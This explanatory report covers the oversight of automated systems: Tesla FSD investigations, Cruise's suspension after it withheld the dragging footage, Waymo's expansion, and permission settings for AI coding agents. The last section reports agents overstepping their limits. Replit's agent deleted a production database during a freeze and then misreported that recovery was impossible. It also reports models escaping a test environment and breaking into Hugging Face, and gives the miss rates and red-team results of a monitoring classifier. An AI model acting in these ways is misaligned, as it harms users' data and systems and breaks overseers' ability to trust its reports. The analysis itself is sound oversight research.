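The traffic-violations inquiry concerns mistakes that even an attentive driver might not be able to correct. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists six crashes in which a Tesla entered a junction against a red light, in at least some cases after stopping. Other Teslas crossed into oncoming lanes or tried to turn onto a road in the wrong direction. Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that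 the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since acted to correct it there.

A driver waiting at a red light has little reason to expect the car to move. If it pulls away at 6 feet per second squared, an ordinary rate, it travels 30 feet in

√(2 × 30 / 6) ≈ 3.2 seconds

In that time the driver has to notice the movement, realise that the light is still red, and brake. NHTSA is therefore asking whether FSD can make sudden moves that leave no time for supervision. If it can, stricter monitoring won't solve the problem. Complaints had risen from 44 to 62 by the time the agency sent Tesla its questions in December 2025, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

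The visibility inquiry concerns cars that fail to detect when their cameras can't see clearly. In 2021, Tesla began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone, with software to detect when glare, fog or dust had obscured their view. In the nine crashes described in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software missed the problem or warned the driver just before impact. One crash, in November 2023, killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported it the following June and began work on an update the next day. Tesla estimated that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

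In July 2026 NHTSA asked for more information about the update and about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considered relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of relying on cameras (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). In March it had said that gaps in Tesla's data might have hidden some crashes. Neither this inquiry nor the one into traffic violations appears to have led to a recall by early December 2026.

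Tesla meanwhile reported more crashes than before. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 in July 2026 with Autopilot or FSD in use, four of them fatal. In August a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed the driver of an oncoming car. The police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, but *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had told NHTSA it had verified that a driver-assistance system was engaged. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases in November.

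These numbers don't show that the software is getting worse. Carmakers must report a fatal crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, whatever the cause, and a record month may reflect more use. But Tesla redacts the details from the public records, so outsiders usually can't tell which system was on or what it did. Without mileage figures, they can't calculate a crash rate either.

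### From supervised cars to robotaxis

Tesla opened its Austin robotaxi service on 22 June 2025. The service used a small number of Model Ys, covered a limited area and carried invited passengers. An employee in the front passenger seat could stop the car. Texas did not require a state permit at the time. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides with no employee on board.

By then people had driven billions of miles with FSD, but the safety record from those miles reflects the software and its drivers together. If, for example, the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles and drivers catch all but one in 1,000, the record will show one crash every 10 million miles, which is excellent. Without a driver, the same software would still make a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and nobody would correct it. Judging the software alone requires knowing how often drivers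 had to intervene to prevent a crash, and Tesla has not published that figure.

The robotaxis' own record is the better evidence, but a small fleet builds it slowly. By RAND's calculation, a fleet would have to drive about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Twenty cars driving 150 miles a day each would take more than three and a half years. A thousand cars would take 26 days, but Tesla would have to trust all of them on the road before it had that evidence.

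On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a car built without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so passengers cannot steer or brake in an emergency. Tesla itself certified that the car meets federal safety standards, as American carmakers do. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, so certification does not show how well the software drives. Several standards also assume that the car has controls for a human driver. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), an audit opened the day the service began, examines how far Tesla's certification relies on treating some standards as inapplicable. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 cars. It did not stop the service, and Tesla has told the agency that it plans to add vehicles and cities gradually.

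Three weeks later NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence was three videos, and nobody had reported a crash. In October the agency began evaluating the allegation (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). If the videos are accurate, no human driver shares the blame, and stricter driver warnings are no longer a remedy. Tesla would have to change how the cars drive or where they may go.

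## Robotaxi permits for Cruise and Waymo

California requires a robotaxi company to get a series of permits from two state agencies, rather than letting it decide for itself when to take the driver out of a car, as Tesla did in Texas. Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, received the final permits in August 2023. Eleven weeks later the state suspended Cruise's permission to operate without a human driver on board, and Cruise never got it back. Waymo kept its permits and expanded to other cities.

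### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates Uber and Lyft, decides whether a company may carry passengers in the car and charge them.

| Step | Who decides | Main conditions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | A person at the wheel who can take over |
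| Testing without one | DMV | 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver |
| Deployment | DMV | 50,000 miles of driverless testing, and a safety case |
| Charging for driverless rides | CPUC | A DMV deployment permit, at least 30 days of operation under it, and a passenger safety plan |

A company that is still testing can carry passengers under a CPUC pilot permit, but CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* says the company may not charge them. If the DMV suspends a company's deployment permit, the company's permission to charge for rides lapses automatically.

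The mileage figures come from rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the rate is below

3 / 50,000 = 60 per million miles

which is about 16 times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. Like the hundred landings that the FAA asked of airlines, the miles can catch ordinary problems but can't prove that the car is safe. The safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe, has to do most of that work.

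### The vote of August 2023

In June 2022, Cruise won the first permit to charge for driverless rides. It allowed 30 cars to operate on selected San Francisco streets between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 mph and not in heavy rain or fog, according to the California Public Utilities Commission. On 10 August 2023, the commission voted 3–1 to let both Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour, with no limit on the number of cars.

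Both companies could already give free driverless rides across the city at any time, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) points out. The vote changed little about what a single car could do, but it removed a reason to keep fleets small, since a company that can't charge fares loses money on every ride.

The city complained mainly about cars that stopped unexpectedly and blocked the street. Three days before the vote, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues told the commission in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) that the city had received almost 600 incident reports since driverless operations began. The fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year, including cars that blocked fire stations or drove into emergency scenes. Jeanine Nicholson, the fire chief, told the Los Angeles Times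 (2023) that the cars were "not ready for prime time". The city asked the commission to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours. It also asked that the fleets grow in fixed increments as performance improved, which would have created a trust ladder.

The commission refused, and CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) approved Waymo's application. Under the resolution, a company needed only a complete application and a reasonable passenger safety plan. A 2020 decision had set no performance thresholds, and the commission left the cars' technical safety to the DMV. It called the city's reports anecdotes and said they were not robust enough to change its conclusions. But the commission had never required companies to report unexpected stops, and the companies had not disclosed how many there were, so the city had little other evidence to offer.

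Both companies' records encouraged the commission. Waymo had reported no collisions with injuries involving its driverless cars in California, and the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* noted that Cruise had reported five collisions under its deployment permit, none with injuries. The city responded with its own analysis, in which Waymo appeared to injure people more often than human drivers. It was based on two collisions in about 1.9 million miles, both involving cars with a safety driver on board. Another vehicle had hit one of the cars from behind, and the other had touched nothing, according to Waymo.

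The commission was right that this was too little data. If two events occur, the expected number could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2, with 95% confidence, so the rate was between

0.24 / 1.9 ≈ 0.13 and 7.2 / 1.9 ≈ 3.8 per million miles

Waymo would be far safer than human drivers at the low end and no safer at the high end. The commission's own evidence was no stronger, because it did not compare either company's clean record with the miles driven. John Reynolds, a commissioner who voted for the permits, said in a CPUC (2023) press release that the data to judge the cars against human drivers did not yet exist.

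A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that had its siren and lights on. InsideEVs reported that the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise did.

### The pedestrian on 5th Street

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street, near Market Street, against the signal. A Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the next few seconds for Cruise, which later filed the analysis with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, and the car travelled about 21 feet in that time. It had barely begun to brake and was doing 18.6 mph when it hit her. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

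The car then did something that an alert human driver would not have done:

1. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on could see only the woman's raised leg. The software lost track of where she was and recorded a collision with the side of the car instead of the front.
2. After a frontal collision the car would have made an emergency stop. After a less severe side collision, its instructions were to pull over in the outermost lane.
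3. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second and set off again.
4. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, until a mismatch between its wheel speeds made the software stop the car.

Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, since a car that stays put may block an ambulance. The fault appeared only when someone was under the car and the software had misjudged where the car hit her. Cruise said this was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles, so it had little chance of finding the fault from its operating record. An engineering analysis of what the car should do after a collision might have revealed it.

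### What Cruise showed the regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired to investigate, pieced together what the company showed to whom on 3 October:

| Audience | What Cruise showed | Whether they learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit her | No |
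| Mayor's office, 10:05 am | The full 45-second video, with connection problems | Nobody discussed it |
| NHTSA, 10:30 am | The same, but the part with the dragging did not play | Not in the meeting; Cruise sent the video later that day |
| DMV, 11:30 am | Disputed | No; it received the full video on 13 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 pm | The full video, several times | Yes, and they asked about it |

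Cruise also says the CPUC declined an offer to see the video. Cruise's staff did not bring up the dragging themselves in any of these meetings. They planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions, although the dragging was described as "the biggest issue" in notes from their preparation for the NHTSA meeting. They were preoccupied with early news reports, which had blamed the Cruise car for the accident and left out the Nissan.

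According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that Cruise showed the department ended when the car first stopped. Cruise's staff insisted they had played all of it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel thought they had at least tried to, but a forensic review could not determine which video the DMV saw. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. It interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors but no regulators.

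A bad connection can't explain why Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports. NHTSA requires these reports to describe what happens before, during and after a crash, but Cruise omitted the dragging from both its first report, filed that afternoon, and a second one ten days after the accident. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had given a paralegal the main responsibility for the reports, with little oversight from its lawyers. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This is hard to reconcile with the law firm's more lenient conclusion.

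### Crash or concealment

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its two main grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Either would have been enough under the state's rules. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the suspension had no set length and that Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

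Some of the evidence suggests that the crash was the main reason for the suspension. The DMV left the safety-driver permit in place, which makes sense if it was worried about how the car behaved with nobody to stop it. The department also wanted to know the technical cause and see tests of the changes before it would consider lifting the suspension. In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to correct the software fault, as Fortune (2024) reported.

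The timing suggests that the missing information mattered at least as much. The DMV had the full video for eleven days before it acted. On 16 October its officials accused Cruise of misleading them, but that evening one of them still talked about closing out the incident and moving on to Cruise's expansion plans. A week later, the governor's office told a Cruise consultant that the DMV was furious and considering revoking the permit. After the fire truck collision in August, the DMV had only asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

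The crash alone would probably have led to a restriction, or to a suspension that ended once Cruise had fixed the software. Restoring a permit is much harder when a regulator relies on a company's own account of its accidents and no longer believes that account. Fixing the software was therefore not enough, and the DMV also asked Cruise to explain why it had not shared the complete data and what it had changed to make sure it would in future.

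All three government penalties were for the missing information:

| Penalty | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC, June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days, at the maximum of $7,500 a day |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Department of Justice, November 2024 | $500,000 | A false record |

Claims Journal (2024) gives the CPUC's calculation. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also records that Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four. Cruise settled with the woman injured in the crash for $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident* (2024).

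These sums were small beside the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise, and the loss of the business was the heavier penalty. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension, its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it laid off 24% of its staff. During 2024 it resumed driving in Arizona and Texas with people at the wheel. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved the work to driver assistance for its own cars. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the accident was not the only reason. But by then Cruise had spent more than a year without a driverless service, while Waymo, its main competitor, was adding cities.

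### Waymo's expansion

| When Waymo opened driverless rides | Area |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | Phoenix |
| August 2023 | San Francisco (paid rides) |
| 2024 | Los Angeles |
| 2025 | Austin and Atlanta |
| January and February 2026 | Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando |

At first, Waymo limited rides in several of these places to selected customers. It also widened its operating domain within cities and, in November 2025, began taking passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco area.

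In California, extending a paid robotaxi service required less scrutiny than starting one. The commissioners voted on Waymo's first permit to charge for driverless rides. In January 2024, Waymo asked to extend paid service to parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula, according to CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150*. Commission staff approved the request on 1 March. They explained in their letter (CPUC (2024)) that staff may decide such a request if it needs only a technical check that it falls within what the commission has already authorised. Waymo did not have to show the CPUC a separate safety record in Los Angeles, although it was a new city with different streets.

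### Comparisons with human drivers

The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo with human drivers appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Waymo's own researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, analyzed 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and compared them with human crash rates for similar vehicles and roads in the same cities.

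| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| Suspected serious injury or death, all types | 85% | 39% to 99% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common, and those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were 82% less common. The researchers sorted the crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo was significantly worse. The estimate for serious injuries is imprecise because there were very few of them, and the true reduction could plausibly have been as small as 39%.

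Waymo employees chose the benchmark and the company supplied the mileage, but the crash reports are public, so outsiders can check much of the work. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, instead compared liability claims, which depend on who was to blame. It found two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. This result and the smaller gap that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found make it very unlikely that Waymo's advantage comes only from how it counts crashes.

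The 2025 comparison covers ordinary streets, mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and ends before Waymo took passengers on freeways. It provides little evidence about driving at 65 mph or in the cities Waymo entered in 2026. Waymo has also changed its software many times since then.

### Why deaths remain uncertain

At least two people had died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo by the end of 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit him. If these were the only deaths in the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026, the rate was between

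0.24 / 271.3 million ≈ 0.09 and 7.2 / 271.3 million ≈ 2.7 per 100 million miles

The American rate in the first half of 2026 was 1.02, well inside that range, so the record is compatible with cars anywhere from ten times safer than human drivers to more than twice as dangerous.

The second possibility is unlikely because there were few serious injuries and, in both crashes, other road users ran into the Waymo. But using injuries to estimate deaths assumes that the two fall together. A rare software fault at high speed could add deaths without changing the number of injuries much, and by June 2026 Waymo had been carrying passengers on freeways for only about eight months.

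### Recalls and school buses

| Waymo recall | Cars | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck while it was under tow at an odd angle |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole in an alley |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passed stopped school buses |

Each recall was a software update, and each covered more cars than the last because the fleet was growing.

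The school-bus fault was the hardest to correct. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo driving around one while children were getting off, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin then reported 19 violations since the start of the school year. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November, but the district soon counted at least five more violations. It asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo refused. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. That month a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation.

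Several things help explain why Waymo kept its authority to operate. Nobody had reported an injury from the school-bus violations, and Waymo could point to a strong record on injuries elsewhere. It acknowledged the fault and filed a recall, so regulators had no dispute with it like the DMV's with Cruise. NHTSA's usual remedy is a recall, which repairs cars without taking away a company's permission to operate. Texas barred cities from regulating driverless cars, and its new state permits, which officials can suspend, became compulsory only in May 2026.

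Even so, the first update was inadequate, and the violations that followed it were a good reason for a partial revocation. No regulator ordered Waymo to keep its cars away from school routes for a couple of hours a day, though this would have been a small burden on the company.

California's April 2026 rules make such a step easier. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, locations or speeds, or bar its cars from certain weather, without suspending the permit. Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and emergency officials can order a fleet to leave an area within two minutes. Companies must also report cars that get stuck, which the city had asked for in 2023. In December 2025, before the rules took effect, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymos stopped in the street. Waymo itself paused the service. The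 rules do not change the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

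## Permissions for AI coding agents

The maker and the user of an AI coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a computer, decide how much it may do alone, whereas California's regulators decide when a robotaxi may carry passengers without a driver. Many users have stopped approving each of their agent's actions. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic began making a second AI model the standard approver in its coding agent, Claude Code. Companies have also restricted agents. Replit, which runs a service for building apps, barred its agent from changing live data after the agent deleted a customer's database, and several US banks have tightened the limits on their own agents.

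### From suggesting code to running unattended

Early coding assistants only suggested code. The programmer accepted a proposed line or kept typing, so a bad suggestion did nothing until a person put it into the program. Agents can act directly, and the user of Claude Code chooses how closely to supervise them:

| Setting | What the software does without asking | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
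| Suggestions only (earlier assistants) | Nothing | Accepts or ignores each suggestion |
| Manual mode | Reads and searches files | Approves most edits, commands and network access |
| Manual mode with standing rules | Also runs any command that fits a rule the user wrote | Approves the rest |
| Approvals switched off | Everything | Can interrupt |
| Auto mode | Everything that a second model doesn't block | Can interrupt, and takes over after repeated blocks |

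Programmers can usually undo a bad edit because they keep earlier versions of their files, but they may not be able to undo a command that deletes a database or sends a password outside the company. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, lists some cases from the company's log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted work from a shared server. Another copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live production database. Each agent was working on its assigned task but went further than the user intended.

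Users can also confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where its commands can't reach anything important. This limits the agent's operating domain without changing how closely the user supervises it, much as Lille walled off its tracks so that trains could run without drivers. Sandboxing takes work because the user has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need network access break the isolation.

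### What users chose

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on how people use these settings. The company analysed millions of interactions, some in Claude Code and others with agents that customers had built on its models. To protect privacy, it had Claude, the model behind the agents, classify the conversations rather than letting staff read them.

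| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20%, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, for users with 750 |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5%, for users with around 10 sessions | About 9%, for more experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes, in late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes, in early January 2026 |

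A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The last row gives the 99.9th percentile, so only one turn in a thousand lasted longer. The median turn stayed close to 45 seconds. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled in about a month.

Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as a steady accumulation of trust, but the figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time the study came out five months later, a user had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start, so the figures don't show how much any one person changed. Anthropic also points out that Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, and some users may have taken a while to change the setting.

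The company sees the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent. That is plausible, but few of the common reasons for interrupting concerned danger. In 32% of cases the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also comes after the agent has started to act, which may be too late if the action can't be undone.

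Agents built by Anthropic's customers appeared to be more closely supervised. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of their actions, which Anthropic treats as an upper bound because Claude sometimes misidentified actions as having human involvement. About 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. These findings cover one company's models over a few months, and about half of the customers' agent activity was software engineering, where results are easier to test than in law or medicine.

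### Why approval prompts lost their value

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of every 100 proposed actions if only three were harmful. A better test is whether people reject the harmful actions.

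Anthropic paid for an experiment to test whether people would refuse a dangerous command in a permission prompt. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The Washington Metro's controllers had a similar problem before the Fort Totten crash, when their computer produced 8,000 alarms a week.

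The number of prompts makes careful review difficult. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that users typically gave about four instructions per session and that each led to around ten actions by the agent. That is roughly 40 actions per session, though some, such as reading a file, need no approval. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A prompt to approve a particular command concerns how the work is done, which users mostly leave to the agent.

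Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of ordinary permission prompts. Many of these rejections are probably requests for a better plan rather than safety objections. Still, people seem to exercise more judgement when the agent asks rarely and about something they have a view on.

By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off. Prompts therefore no longer protected many users, including some who still saw them.

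### A second model as approver

Auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, handles a proposed action as follows:

1. Reading files, searching, and editing files inside the project go ahead without review.
2. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to a classifier. This second model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations of them.
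3. The classifier makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the case again with more reasoning, and the second decision counts.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, approval returns to the user.

Anthropic published error rates for the quick check alone and for the two stages together:

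| Test | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, among 10,000 real ones by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions let through, among 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data outside let through, among 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system much less annoying but somewhat less safe. With the quick check alone, a session of 40 reviewed actions would contain three or four wrongful blocks, and users would probably switch the approver off. With both stages, there would be about one wrongful block in every six such sessions, but the approver lets through more than twice as many overreaching actions.

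The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday risk because the 52 actions really happened, but it is also the least certain. It represents about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from roughly 10% to 30%. Anthropic found the 52 cases because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore omits any overreach that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do worse on such cases.

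Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had switched approvals off, but "arguably a regression" for those who checked every action carefully.

### The evidence for making it the default

Five months later, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, starting on 14 August 2026. The company said auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

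The main evidence came from the experiment with the 1,053 testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands (89.0%), while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%, so a typical reviewer would have added almost nothing.

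A second approver helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first, like the spare channels in an autopilot. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about

116 × 0.136 ≈ 16

of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They caught six, which suggests that some commands were harder for both.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is limited because it leaves out how often each kind of session was flagged. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, auto mode would have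 had the higher rate of serious harm per session. Users also chose their own mode, and may have done so to suit the task.

Outside testers tried to defeat the system. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran artificial attacks, and the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hostile instructions hidden in outside content could make an agent do harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran with a similar automatic reviewer in Codex, the company's coding agent.

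The Trajectory Labs result is stronger evidence about the Claude models than about auto mode. With approvals switched off and no approver, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded. If the firm ran the same 720 attempts on each of three models, the rate amounts to about two successes in 2,160, too few to show that the approver made any difference.

One of the customer examples is also less persuasive than Anthropic suggests. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action, which Anthropic calls evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 20 reviewed actions has an 8% chance of at least one wrongful block, and one with 40 has a 15% chance. Gusto could have seen blocks in about a tenth of its sessions even if its agents never attempted anything dangerous.

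### Typical reviewers and careful ones

The August evidence compares auto mode with typical human approval. The testers worked in an artificial environment, on code that wasn't theirs, and had nothing to lose if a command did damage. A developer working on her own company's systems might pay more attention. Anthropic itself describes the comparison as a test against what an average user does when clicking through prompts, and the test did not measure people who read every command.

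A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 95% of dangerous commands. Then the shares that get through are

typical reviewer: 100% − 13.6% = 86.4%

auto mode: 100% − 89% = 11%

careful reviewer: 100% − 95% = 5%

Auto mode wrongly lets through just over an eighth as many commands as the typical reviewer, but more than twice as many as the careful one. A reviewer who correctly judges 95% of the commands she reads would have to read about 94% of them, hour after hour, to match auto mode. Some people working on critical systems may manage that for a while, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it of most users.

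The August results don't contradict what Anthropic wrote in March. Auto mode is probably safer than what most users were doing, though it may be less safe than what a few were doing. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The change of default also missed some of the people with the most to gain, those who had switched approvals off. They and others who had already chosen a different default might see a single invitation to change, and users who had pinned a setting saw no difference. The new default mostly affected people who had never touched the setting and were still getting prompts. For them it replaced a weak human check with a stronger automatic one, whereas users with approvals off would have gained a check they didn't have.

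Auto mode also increases the amount of work that nobody watches. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes for review, though keener users may have adopted it first. At the rates in the experiment, an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before auto mode let through as many as a typical reviewer does, so a 25% increase would not cancel out auto mode's advantage.

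In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would extend the auto mode default to most Claude apps on the same plans, although its published data covered only Claude Code. By early December Claude Code started in auto mode by default in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users can switch back to manual approval at any time.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

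In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's agent. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and SaaStr says he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. After nine days of work, the agent still deleted the app's production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. He tried anyway and recovered it, Fortune (2025) reported.

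The freeze was only an instruction. The agent still had access to the database, just as Washington's trains still had an automatic mode during the years when a rule barred operators from using it. Replit also used one database for testing and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised, so a mistake in testing could destroy real records.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). Within days he announced separate databases for development and production, better tools for restoring data, and a mode that let the agent discuss plans without changing anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the separate databases were in beta by late July.

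Replit took away only the access that had caused the damage. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read a copy of the production database but can't change the data in it. It can still alter the development database freely. Changes to the development database's structure, such as a deleted column, reach the production database only when the user publishes the app. Replit then flags any change that could remove data, lets the user try it on a temporary copy, and applies it only after the user approves. This requires approval far less often than a prompt for every command would.

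This remedy doesn't depend on a more obedient agent or a more watchful user, but it has gaps. Lemkin objected that the changes still did not enforce a code freeze, so an agent told to leave a program alone could still edit it. Some older apps may still use one database for both development and production, and Replit publishes instructions for identifying these apps and separating their databases.

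### Banks restrict their own agents

Banks gave their agents limited authority at first. In mid-2025 the American bank BNY was using an agent that found weaknesses in its systems and wrote code to fix them, then submitted the fixes to a human manager for approval, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*. By late 2026 banks were using agents in payments, wealth management and other work.

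In November 2026 several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening those limits, as Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported. They were reacting to an accident elsewhere. In July, experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several banks then set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems. Their new limits include:

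- a maximum time that an agent can keep working;
- fewer credentials, with passwords and records out of the agent's reach;
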